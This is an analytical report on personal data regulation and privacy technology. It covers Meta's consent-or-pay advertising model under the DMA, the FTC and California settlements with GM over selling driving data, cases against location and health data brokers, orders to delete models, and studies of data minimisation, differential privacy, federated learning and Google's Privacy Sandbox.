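Meta also complains, in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), that "the goalposts kept shifting" and that the Commission's feedback was inconsistent. Barczentewicz adds that the Commission ignored the small businesses that rely on Meta to find customers. The experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues gives this some support, since small advertisers would lose disproportionately without off-site data. In its decision, as Barczentewicz quotes it, the Commission answers the related complaint about Meta's own losses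 by stating that complying with the DMA is not "conditional upon preserving the profits" that gatekeepers made before it.

The €200 million fine was small for Meta. Barczentewicz puts the maximum, 10% of worldwide turnover, at €15.2 billion, so the fine was about half a day's revenue. Having to change the model could cost Meta far more.

### The less personalised option

Meta had already added a third option in November 2024, while the Commission was still investigating. People who chose the free service could ask for "less personalised ads". Meta still selects these ads using people's age, gender, location and device, how they respond to ads, and what they are looking at on its services. Some of these ads cannot be skipped. The Commission questioned Meta's decision to preselect fully personalised advertising.

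In December 2025 Meta agreed to require everyone who chose advertisements to decide between personalised and less personalised ones. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) called this the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice, although a less personalised version had existed for a year.

Meta (2026) describes the new screens it introduced in January 2026. A user first chooses between paying and using the service free with advertisements. If she chooses advertisements, she must agree to the use of her personal data for them. She then chooses between personalised and less personalised advertisements. Her feed remains personalised whichever she picks. Meta said that from March, people would no longer be able to dismiss the request.

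A subscription costs €5.99 a month on a computer, plus €4 for each extra linked account, or €7.99 a month in the phone apps, plus €5 for each extra account. Someone who uses both Facebook and Instagram on her phone would pay €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year.

In March 2026, Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also signed, asked the Commission to impose regular penalty payments until Meta complies. The campaign groups want Meta to show all three options on the first screen with equal prominence, and to remove the advertising breaks from the less personalised version, since Meta could stop using the data without adding them. They call the current model "consent-consent-or-pay" because even the less personalised advertisements depend on personal data.

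The groups' demand for a version that uses no personal data goes beyond the EDPB's opinion, which allows a free alternative with less personal data or none. But they are right that even one session can reveal a lot. A person who lingers over posts about debt reveals something sensitive to Meta, even without a long-term record. A single conversation with a chatbot can do the same.

The order of Meta's screens may matter as much as the data. In a banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues, hiding "reject all" on a settings page sharply reduced refusals. The effect could be much smaller for Meta because people cannot avoid its second choice.

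### How to find out whether the choice is free

The Court and the EDPB judged whether people could choose freely mainly from market position, price, the available alternatives and the design of the screens. Such evidence can show that people are under pressure, but not how many would choose differently without that pressure. The Commission asked Meta for evidence about the less personalised option in practice, and said in December 2025 that it would look at how many people chose the new version. Meta's public account of the new screens does not include those figures.

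Uptake alone would be hard to interpret. If 1% of people subscribe, the other 99% may like personalised advertising, or they may not want to pay €156 a year. An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose Meta randomly showed 10,000 people all three options together and another 10,000 its current sequence of screens. If 45% of the first group and 15% of the second chose less personalised advertisements, the layout would have changed the decision of at least three people in ten. Meta could test different fees in the same way.

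The result would still not show how much influence is too much. Regulators would have to decide that, and in the meantime the law places the burden of proof on the company.

### Limits that consent cannot lift, and proposed reforms

Some European rules on personalised advertising apply even if a person consents. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to anyone they know with reasonable certainty is a child. Platforms also cannot use sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, to profile people for advertising. The largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, so a Facebook user can change her feed separately from her advertisements.

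The AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, either by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or poverty. It does not treat ordinary lawful advertising as manipulation, so the ban is likely to affect only extreme forms of personalisation.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that a record would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could weaken protection for coded identifiers that pass between advertising firms, depending on whether each firm can match them to people. Another change would let people refuse cookies through a browser setting, which most participants surveyed by Farronato and colleagues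 said they would prefer. Websites would have to respect the setting, but the proposal exempts media companies because they depend on advertising. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve these changes before they become law.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, so any new duties for companies are probably years away.

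## American cases on the resale and secondary use of personal data

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The FTC and the states mostly act against companies that they believe have already misled or harmed people. Their case files are useful evidence because investigators can obtain contracts, sign-up screens and internal records that show where data went. One of the most detailed files concerns General Motors (GM), which sold data on where and how its customers drove.

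### How GM's driving data reached insurers

GM's OnStar service connects a car to the company's network to summon help after a crash or give directions. A feature called Smart Driver gave customers feedback on their driving and awarded them badges. The FTC's *Complaint* against GM describes two programs that collected data from the cars.

| | Location program | Smart Driver program |
|---|---|---|
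| Cars covered | About 500,000 at first, later about nine million | Those enrolled in Smart Driver |
| Data | Position, speed and direction every three seconds | Hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 mph and seat belt use, with the time and place |
| Buyers | Wejo, a car data company, and later Jacobs, a consulting firm | Verisk, LexisNexis, Wejo and Jacobs |
| Uses | Transport planning, measuring outdoor advertising, choosing sites for shops | Reports on drivers for insurers, among others |

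A location reading every three seconds adds up to 600 records in a half-hour drive. One customer's records were detailed enough to show the car's movements around a hospital's parking garage.

Customers usually enrolled at the dealership, through three screens. On the first, they could accept OnStar's terms, but anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that they would lose services including automatic crash response. The second offered Smart Driver together with alerts about problems such as low tyre pressure, and customers had to accept or decline both together. The third summarised the customer's choices but left out Smart Driver. None of the screens disclosed that GM would sell the data. GM also told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of several notifications about the car's health.

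Verisk and LexisNexis are consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for businesses such as insurers. They used each car's identification number to link its data to a person, and their reports typically covered six months of driving. Insurers then raised some drivers' premiums and refused or cancelled cover for others. Many drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer sent a notice explaining its decision, and one told GM, "They said nothing about reporting it to a third party."

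GM ended its agreements with both agencies in March 2024, after the New York Times reported on the sales. GM kept sending Smart Driver data to Jacobs until 5 April.

The FTC does not estimate how many drivers paid more, how much more they paid, or how many may have paid less because the data showed that they drove carefully. An insurers' association objected that stopping the sales would harm consumers and limit competition in insurance priced by driving behaviour. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) said that drivers could still send their data directly to an insurer in return for a discount. This preserves much of the benefit for drivers who agree to share their data, but it may not fully protect those who refuse. If mostly careful drivers volunteer, an insurer can infer that the others are riskier, which is another data externality.

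### What GM has to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2026 bars GM from giving driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, even if the driver agrees. Most of its other requirements last 20 years:

- GM must get consent before it collects, uses or shares the data, with a separate request for each unrelated service. The request must state the purpose and identify the recipients, and cannot be buried in a privacy policy.
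- It cannot make a car or service worse to punish someone for refusing, unless the feature technically needs the data.
- Customers can obtain a copy of their data, ask GM to delete it, and turn off location tracking if their car has the necessary technology.
- GM had 180 days to delete the data it already held, unless the customer agreed to let it keep the data or an exception applied.

The exceptions are broad. For example, GM can use the data without consent to develop products, though not for marketing, and can share it with outsiders for this purpose only if it is de-identified. The deletion rule is also hard to enforce. GM proves its own compliance with a written statement and has to ask earlier buyers to delete the data they bought. It can resume selling to a buyer once that buyer confirms receiving the request, even if the buyer has deleted nothing.

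Drivers received no money. The FTC said the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* prevented it from obtaining any in this case.

### How much a settlement proves

GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

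Some of the FTC's allegations are stronger than others. The FTC describes particular contracts and reproduces parts of the enrolment screens, and GM has publicly said it stopped sharing data with the two agencies. The evidence on what customers understood is weaker, because it includes complaints from people who were already unhappy. A survey of randomly chosen Smart Driver customers would have been better evidence.

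Regulators also do not choose their cases at random. They are likely to prefer serious, provable violations, so ten successful cases against data brokers would not show that most brokers break the law. A company that hides its data sales well may never appear in enforcement records. When California's privacy regulator asked GM about its data practices in 2023, GM did not mention Verisk or LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

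Companies can exaggerate their use of data too. In August 2026, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 to settle allegations that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). Sales material is therefore poor evidence of what a company does with people's data.

### The test for an unfair practice

The FTC accused GM of deceiving its customers and of treating them unfairly. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The same test applies to personalised pricing.

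GM's data sales fit the first part well, because a higher insurance premium is a financial loss. The FTC also counted the loss of privacy about people's daily movements as a harm. On the second part, customers could not weigh sales they did not know about. GM could say they were free to decline OnStar, but declining also meant giving up crash response.

The FTC gives the third part the least attention. It states that the benefits do not outweigh the injury, but estimates neither. Road planners may benefit from location data, and insurers can use driving records to match premiums more closely to risk. The FTC's best argument is that GM could have provided much of this benefit with consent. Only benefits that would disappear if GM had to ask first should count against the injury.

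The test is harder to apply when nobody has lost money. The FTC sued Kochava, a data broker, in 2022 for selling location data that could reveal visits to places such as clinics and churches. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the first complaint because the alleged privacy intrusion was not severe enough, as the judge recalled in his *Memorandum Decision and Order*. The FTC added more facts, and he let the case proceed. According to MediaPost's *Kochava Must Face FTC Privacy Charges, Judge Confirms*, he called the alleged invasion of privacy "substantial both in quantity and quality", because Kochava supplied location histories together with details such as religion, ethnicity and marital status.

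At that stage the judge had to assume the FTC's facts were true. Kochava settled before a trial could test them, so the case gives only limited support to the view that a loss of privacy is enough by itself. The legal article *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* criticises the judge's rulings, which held that an intangible injury can be substantial.

### Location and health data

The FTC has made similar allegations against several other companies. The table summarises its claims, which the companies settled without a trial.

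| Company and year of settlement | Data | Who received it | Injury alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochava, 2026 | Location of hundreds of millions of devices, linked to names, addresses and personal traits | Its business customers | Exposure of visits to sensitive places; risk of stigma and discrimination |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Location from phone apps, including visits to medical offices | Businesses and private government contractors | Exposure of sensitive visits; risk of discrimination or violence |
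| Gravy Analytics, 2024 | Location, and inferences about health, religion and politics | Businesses and, through a subsidiary, government agencies | Exposure of sensitive traits; risk of stigma, discrimination or violence |
| Mobilewalla, 2024 | Location, much of it from advertising auctions | Advertisers, data brokers and analytics firms | Exposure of sensitive visits and home addresses |
| GoodRx, 2023 | Medicines and health conditions | Facebook, Google and other advertising companies | Exposure of medical conditions |
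| BetterHelp, 2023 | Email addresses and facts about people's use of therapy | Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies | Exposure of the fact that someone had sought therapy |

The Mobilewalla case concerned data from the auctions that many websites and apps use to sell advertising space. An exchange sends details of the person and their device to many potential bidders so that they can decide what to bid. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept this information even when it lost the auction. Someone's location could therefore be sold even if Mobilewalla had never shown them an advertisement.

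GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs. The FTC alleged that it uploaded lists of contact details for people who had bought particular medicines, such as those for heart disease, so that Facebook could find their accounts and GoodRx could show them health advertisements. These lists contained ordinary email addresses and phone numbers, but being on one revealed something about a person's health.

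BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for customer refunds two years after the Supreme Court ruling that the FTC cited in the GM case. That ruling therefore does not stop a company from agreeing to pay.

Kochava's settlement does not ban all sales of location data. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed with the court in May, bans the sale of data about visits to places such as clinics, churches, schools and shelters, unless the person has asked for a service that needs the data and has consented. The list of places does not include people's homes. The order's definition of precise location data also excludes data used for cybersecurity, fraud prevention or national security work by federal agencies.

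### Orders to delete models

Deleting a person's records does not remove what a model has learned from them. In the running-shoe example, the shop could erase the shopper's clicks and the vector that describes her tastes. But her clicks also helped to set the trail shoe's vector, which would not change, so the shop would keep some of the benefit of data it should not have had.

The FTC has ordered some companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, a photo storage app, misled customers about when it used facial recognition, then used their photos to develop the technology. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms built on data that their weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

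In 2023, the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. The system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it did so more often in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid had to stop using such systems for five years and delete the system's images and any models developed from them.

Such orders are hard to check because a model does not contain a readable list of the records it was trained on. Engineers may also have used the model to label training data for another model or as the starting point for a newer version. Someone has to decide which of these later models must also be deleted, and usually only the company has records of how they were made. Membership inference attacks can sometimes detect a person's data in a model, but they make too many mistakes to prove that a company has complied.

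An independent assessor with access to the company's training logs could do better. If the company said that its current model did not derive from the banned data, the assessor could train a new model on the permitted data and compare their performance. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, though a small one would not prove that the company had complied.

The deletion requirement in the FTC's order against GM covers data "generated algorithmically", which would include a driver's safety score, but does not mention models trained on the data. The order also binds GM but not the companies that bought the data, so Verisk and LexisNexis could keep any models they built to rate drivers.

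### California's use of purpose limitation

The FTC's case against GM rests mainly on the lack of notice and consent. California also argued that GM had no right to use the data for an unrelated purpose. Since 2023, the state's privacy law has required purpose limitation and data minimisation, as the GDPR does.

GM collected the data to run OnStar and Smart Driver, then sold it to help insurers rate drivers. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement With GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026) highlights the argument that disclosure would not have made this sale lawful. The California Attorney General was more cautious, writing that the two purposes "likely would not have been compatible" even if GM had told its customers.

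The evidence on data minimisation is particularly strong. GM sold LexisNexis data on where people parked, although LexisNexis did not use location in its driver ratings. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations. California bars insurers from using this kind of driving data to set premiums, so insurers had no lawful use for the reports on Californians and had not ordered any.

Californians therefore lost privacy but did not pay higher premiums. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, the largest penalty under the state's privacy law at the time, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s Seat* (2026). That is about 64% of the roughly $20 million GM made nationwide from selling data to the two agencies. The Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) records that GM admitted no liability and that the court heard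 no evidence, so California's reading of purpose limitation remains untested.

The Texas Attorney General also sued GM under the state's consumer protection law. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million to settle claims by California's privacy regulator that it had shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out. Bode, Cushing and Masnick report in *location data* that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in June for the Federal Communications Commission, which had fined AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

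California may also apply purpose limitation to personalised pricing. In January 2026 its attorney general began asking retailers, grocers and hotels how they use personal data to set prices and whether they run pricing experiments, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, explains the reasoning with the example of a shopper who expects a website to use her browsing to recommend products but not to set her price.

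This argument is harder to make than the one against GM. Insurance ratings have little to do with calling an ambulance, but a shop could argue that setting a price is part of selling shoes. The attorney general has focused on pricing "without proper disclosure", which suggests that a clear notice might be enough. If so, purpose limitation would add little to the disclosure New York already requires.

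## Trials of technical safeguards

Laws and settlements can limit how companies use personal data, but companies often object that their services would get worse. Alibaba's experiment supports this objection in the extreme case of removing all personal data from its recommendations. Researchers have also tested milder limits, such as keeping less of each person's history, adding noise to results or leaving data on the person's own device.

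### How much history a recommender needs

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation says that a company should use only the data it needs. This is hard to apply to personalisation, because a shop can sell shoes without knowing a customer's history, but a little more history might always improve its suggestions. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) proposed a practical test: data is unnecessary if the recommendations are about as good without it.

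Researchers tested how well recommenders work with less data about each person, using film ratings from about 2,500 people. They trained two recommenders on the full records of 70% of these people, then gave the recommenders only a few ratings from each of the others. One recommender matched people with similar tastes. With 15 ratings per person, which meant withholding 79% of the data on average, its ranking score fell from 0.777 to 0.762, where 1 is perfect. With one rating per person, it fell to 0.681.

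The other recommender used matrix factorisation and scored about 0.79 whether it had one rating or all of them. The full history therefore added almost nothing to the ranking in this test, probably because the ranking depended mostly on general facts such as a film's average rating. This weakens the result as support for minimisation.

Some people also had large losses, although the average loss was small. Biega and colleagues could not predict well who these people would be. For the recommender based on similar tastes, facts such as how many films a person had rated explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses. The researchers suggest that people whom the system already served badly lose the most, but in their data, people with more accurate predictions at the start tended to lose more. Some of that may be chance, because unusually good initial predictions had more room to get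 worse.

*What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) dealt with unequal losses by setting a target for each person. The researchers' software looked for the smallest part of each history that kept a chosen share of that person's recommendation quality. They tested it with ItemKNN, a simple recommender that matches similar items, and EASE, a more accurate one. The table shows the best result from any of their main search methods.

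| Dataset | EASE, 98% of quality | ItemKNN, 98% of quality | EASE, 100% of quality | ItemKNN, 100% of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 49% of history needed | 27% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens (films) | 61% | 16% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Million Song | 67% | 49% | 97.8% | 88.2% |

Accepting a 2% loss of quality made it possible to delete between a third and five-sixths of the data, though deletion was almost pointless when no loss was allowed. A regulator enforcing data minimisation would therefore have to decide how much quality a company should give up, and the law does not set a figure.

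The amount of data needed also depends on the recommender. ItemKNN needed less data, but on Netflix it scored 0.324 with users' full histories, while EASE scored 0.375 with about half of each history. A company could therefore meet a deletion target by choosing a recommender that needs less data but performs worse.

People with long histories could lose a larger share of their records, probably because many of those records repeated the same information. That share still differed a great deal among people with equally long histories, and Leysen and colleagues suspect that varied or unusual tastes take more data to describe.

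Their method does not reduce what a company collects, because the software needs the full history before it can decide what to delete. On the Netflix dataset, it had to run EASE about 6,300 times per person. Both studies also trained their recommenders on other people's full histories. They show that a company can often serve a customer with less of her own data, but not that it could build the service with less data from everyone.

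### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy adds random noise when a company publishes a figure or trains a model, so that any given result is almost as likely without a person's record as with it. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be:

P(result with her record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without her record)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. Someone who sees the result can therefore raise the odds that it used her record by a factor of at most *e*^ε. If they started with an even guess, the most certain they can become is

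*e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε)

A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. If a shop reports how many people bought a product, and each person can change the count by at most one, the typical error with a standard method is √2/ε.

| ε | Most certain an even guess can become | Typical error in the count | Error as a share of 20 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 14 | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.4 | 7% |
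| 4 | 98% | 0.35 | 2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.18 | 1% |

An error of 14 would ruin a small shop's figures but would hardly matter to a retailer with 2,000 sales. The error also grows with the number of questions if the total ε is fixed, because the values of ε add up. If the same person could appear in 100 counts and the total ε had to stay at 1, each count would get an ε of only 0.01, and the typical error would rise to 141.

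Companies using differential privacy have often chosen values of ε that give only a weak formal guarantee. Apple, for example, has used an ε of 4 for each daily report on which emoji a person types. In the worst case, one such report could raise an attacker's confidence in a guess from 50% to 98%. A real attacker will often learn much less, but an announcement that a product uses differential privacy is of little use without the value of ε.

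Apple adds the noise on each phone, so people do not have to trust Apple with their true answers, but the estimates are far less accurate than if a company collected the true answers and added noise to the total. For example, a company might want to estimate how many of its 10,000 customers have a habit, when the true share is 5% and ε is 1. If the phones randomly change some answers, the estimate will typically be off by about one percentage point. If the company adds noise to the total instead, the noise will typically shift the estimate by about 0.014 points.

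### Why advertisers can still learn about groups

Differential privacy is meant to let people learn about groups while hiding individuals. Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2026) prove in *Making Sense of Private Advertising* that any useful advertising system must reveal something about its audience, whatever protection it gives each person.

A company selling meal kits might show two advertisements to 5,000 people each on its mailing list, one with a toddler in the picture and one without. The first might lead to 300 sales and the second to 200. Differential privacy noise with an ε of 1 would change each figure by one or two sales, so the company could still conclude that many people on the list probably have young children. It could then run further tests, such as whether those parents prefer healthy meals.

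The proof relies on the same logic. Reports on advertisements are useful only if the results depend on how well an advertisement suits its audience. If parents are more likely to buy, the number of sales necessarily contains some information about how many parents saw the advertisement. With noise, the company can still learn this, but it needs a larger campaign.

This matters more when the advertiser knows who is in the group, as with a mailing list. Hogan and colleagues compare it to revealing that members of a science fiction book club have an unusually high rate of cancer. Each member then looks more likely to be ill, even though nobody's record has been exposed.

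The proof shows that some information must leak, but it does not show that the leak is always harmful. Hogan and colleagues accept that advertisements chosen only by a page's subject can also reveal things about readers, though people generally mind them less. The researchers therefore want reporting tools to account for how sensitive an audience category is, as well as how much information a report contains. A platform could, for instance, give advertisers less detailed results for an audience interested in a disease than for one interested in running.

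### Keeping the data on the phone

In federated learning, people's records stay on their devices. A server sends the current model to many phones, each phone works out how its owner's data would change the model, and the server combines the changes.

The changes a customer's phone sends to the server can reveal which products she has rated, even if the server never receives her history. In matrix factorisation, her ratings alter only the vectors of the products she has rated. If her phone sends a change to the trail shoe's vector and to no other, the server's operator can tell that she rated the trail shoe.

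A technique called secure aggregation can prevent this by letting the server learn only the total. Suppose two phones have to report the numbers 3 and 5. They share a random number, say 50, which one adds to its number and the other subtracts. The server receives 53 and −45, which reveal little separately but add up to 8. Real systems do this with many phones.

A model trained with federated learning may still contain traces of individual records, so companies can add differential privacy. Neither technique stops a company from learning about people when they use the service. For example, if a shopper clicks on an advertisement that her phone picked privately, the advertiser learns that she belongs to the advertisement's target audience.

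### Google's Privacy Sandbox

The largest trial of technical safeguards in advertising was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. Topics gave advertisers a person's general interests without a list of the sites she had visited. Protected Audience ran advertising auctions on the person's device, mainly for remarketing (showing people products they have already looked at). Attribution Reporting gave advertisers counts, with noise added, of the sales that followed their advertisements.

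The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) supervised Google's Privacy Sandbox project because it feared that Google would restrict its rivals' tracking while keeping its own. In early 2024 Google blocked third-party cookies in a random 1% of Chrome browsers. Three-quarters of these had the Privacy Sandbox tools and the rest did not. Another 1% kept their cookies for comparison. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) brings together the results from Google and from other companies and researchers.

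| Change when the new tools replaced cookies | Google's tests | Other testers |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' revenue per view | −27% and −15% on two platforms | −30% (median of ten) |
| Advertisers' spending | −14% and −11% on two platforms | −42%, −60% and −67% |
| Share of views that led to a click | +4% on one platform | −12% to −67% |
| Delay in loading advertisements | Not reported | +19% to about +200% |

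Much of the gap in spending probably comes from the type of advertising. Several of the other testers specialised in remarketing, which depends heavily on cookies, and Google's own remarketing campaigns on one platform lost about half their spending. Google also ran its test before most other companies had begun using the tools at scale.

The noise in Attribution Reporting also caused problems. Several testers found that its sales figures were off by 20–50%, partly because few companies had set the tool up fully. Results improved when testers reduced the noise, and they generally wanted the highest ε available. Google allowed values of up to 64, at which the odds in the formal guarantee could rise by a factor of about six billion billion billion, so advertisers were in effect asking for almost no protection. One tester also found that the default settings favoured large advertisers, who have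 enough sales to stand out from the noise.

Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, used the same experiment to study more than 200 million views of advertisements on over 5,000 publishers' sites. Blocking cookies lowered revenue by 29.1% without the new tools and by 27.9% with them, according to MediaCat's *Study*. The tools therefore recovered very little of the loss:

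(29.1 − 27.9) / 29.1 = 4%

The tools did better for advertisers who used them. In a separate study of remarketing, Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu found that Protected Audience recovered 46% of the clicks lost without cookies. Low adoption helps explain the difference, because the measured benefit would be zero if nobody used the tools, as Johnson told AdExchanger in *PAAPI could be as effective for retargeting as third parties cookies*. Slow loading also cost publishers money.

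Google blocked cookies at random in the experiment, which therefore gives better evidence of what cookies are worth than the earlier estimates of about 4% and 52%. Revenue fell by about 35% on views where a cookie would have been available, and by about 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the study, and Johnson also co-wrote the 52% estimate.

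Even this figure may not show what publishers would lose under a complete ban because, as in the earlier studies, advertisers could move their money to people they could still track. The CMA's summary of the trial covers revenue, clicks, sales and delays, but not how much less companies could learn about each person.

In July 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies and proposed to ask users whether to keep them. It abandoned that proposal in April 2025. In October, it retired Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting and several other tools, and the CMA (2025) released it from its commitments. Fewer than 20% of sites had adopted Protected Audience auctions. The Boston University researchers say that their results and those of other studies influenced Google's decision.

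Competition was also an obstacle, because removing cookies could have protected people's privacy while strengthening Google, the company that already knew most about them. In Google's tests of Attribution Reporting, 15% of campaigns on its search engine had errors above 20% in their sales figures. On two of its three products for advertising on other companies' sites, more than two-thirds of campaigns had errors that large in their figures for sales that followed a click.

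### Problems that remain after a model is protected

A privacy guarantee about a model's training does not cover data that the system receives later. A shop might train its assistant with strong differential privacy, then let it read a shopper's profile, past conversations and calendar. The assistant could then reveal her medical appointment even though the model never trained on her data. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore distinguish three claims that companies should not treat as equivalent: that a model is differentially private, that it has not memorised someone's data, and that the whole system protects that person's privacy.

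One proposal is for audits to check the four channels through which information can leak, and whether each piece of information is needed for the task. A travel assistant needs to know a user's destination, for example, but not their medical history. Such audits can find problems that a mathematical guarantee does not cover, but they cannot prove that none remain.

Many problems of consent and fairness would remain even if no personal data leaked. A phone could calculate a personalised price without sending the shopper's history anywhere, and the shopper might still pay more than another customer. If a company added noise to people's data and then used it for a new purpose, those people would still not have agreed to that use. An advertising auction run on people's phones can show a job advertisement mostly to men for the same reasons as one run on a server.

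Correcting unfairness can require more personal data. Meta's Variance Reduction System, for example, uses estimates of users' race. Biega and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, so a company may need to process more information about underrepresented groups to make its service work for them.
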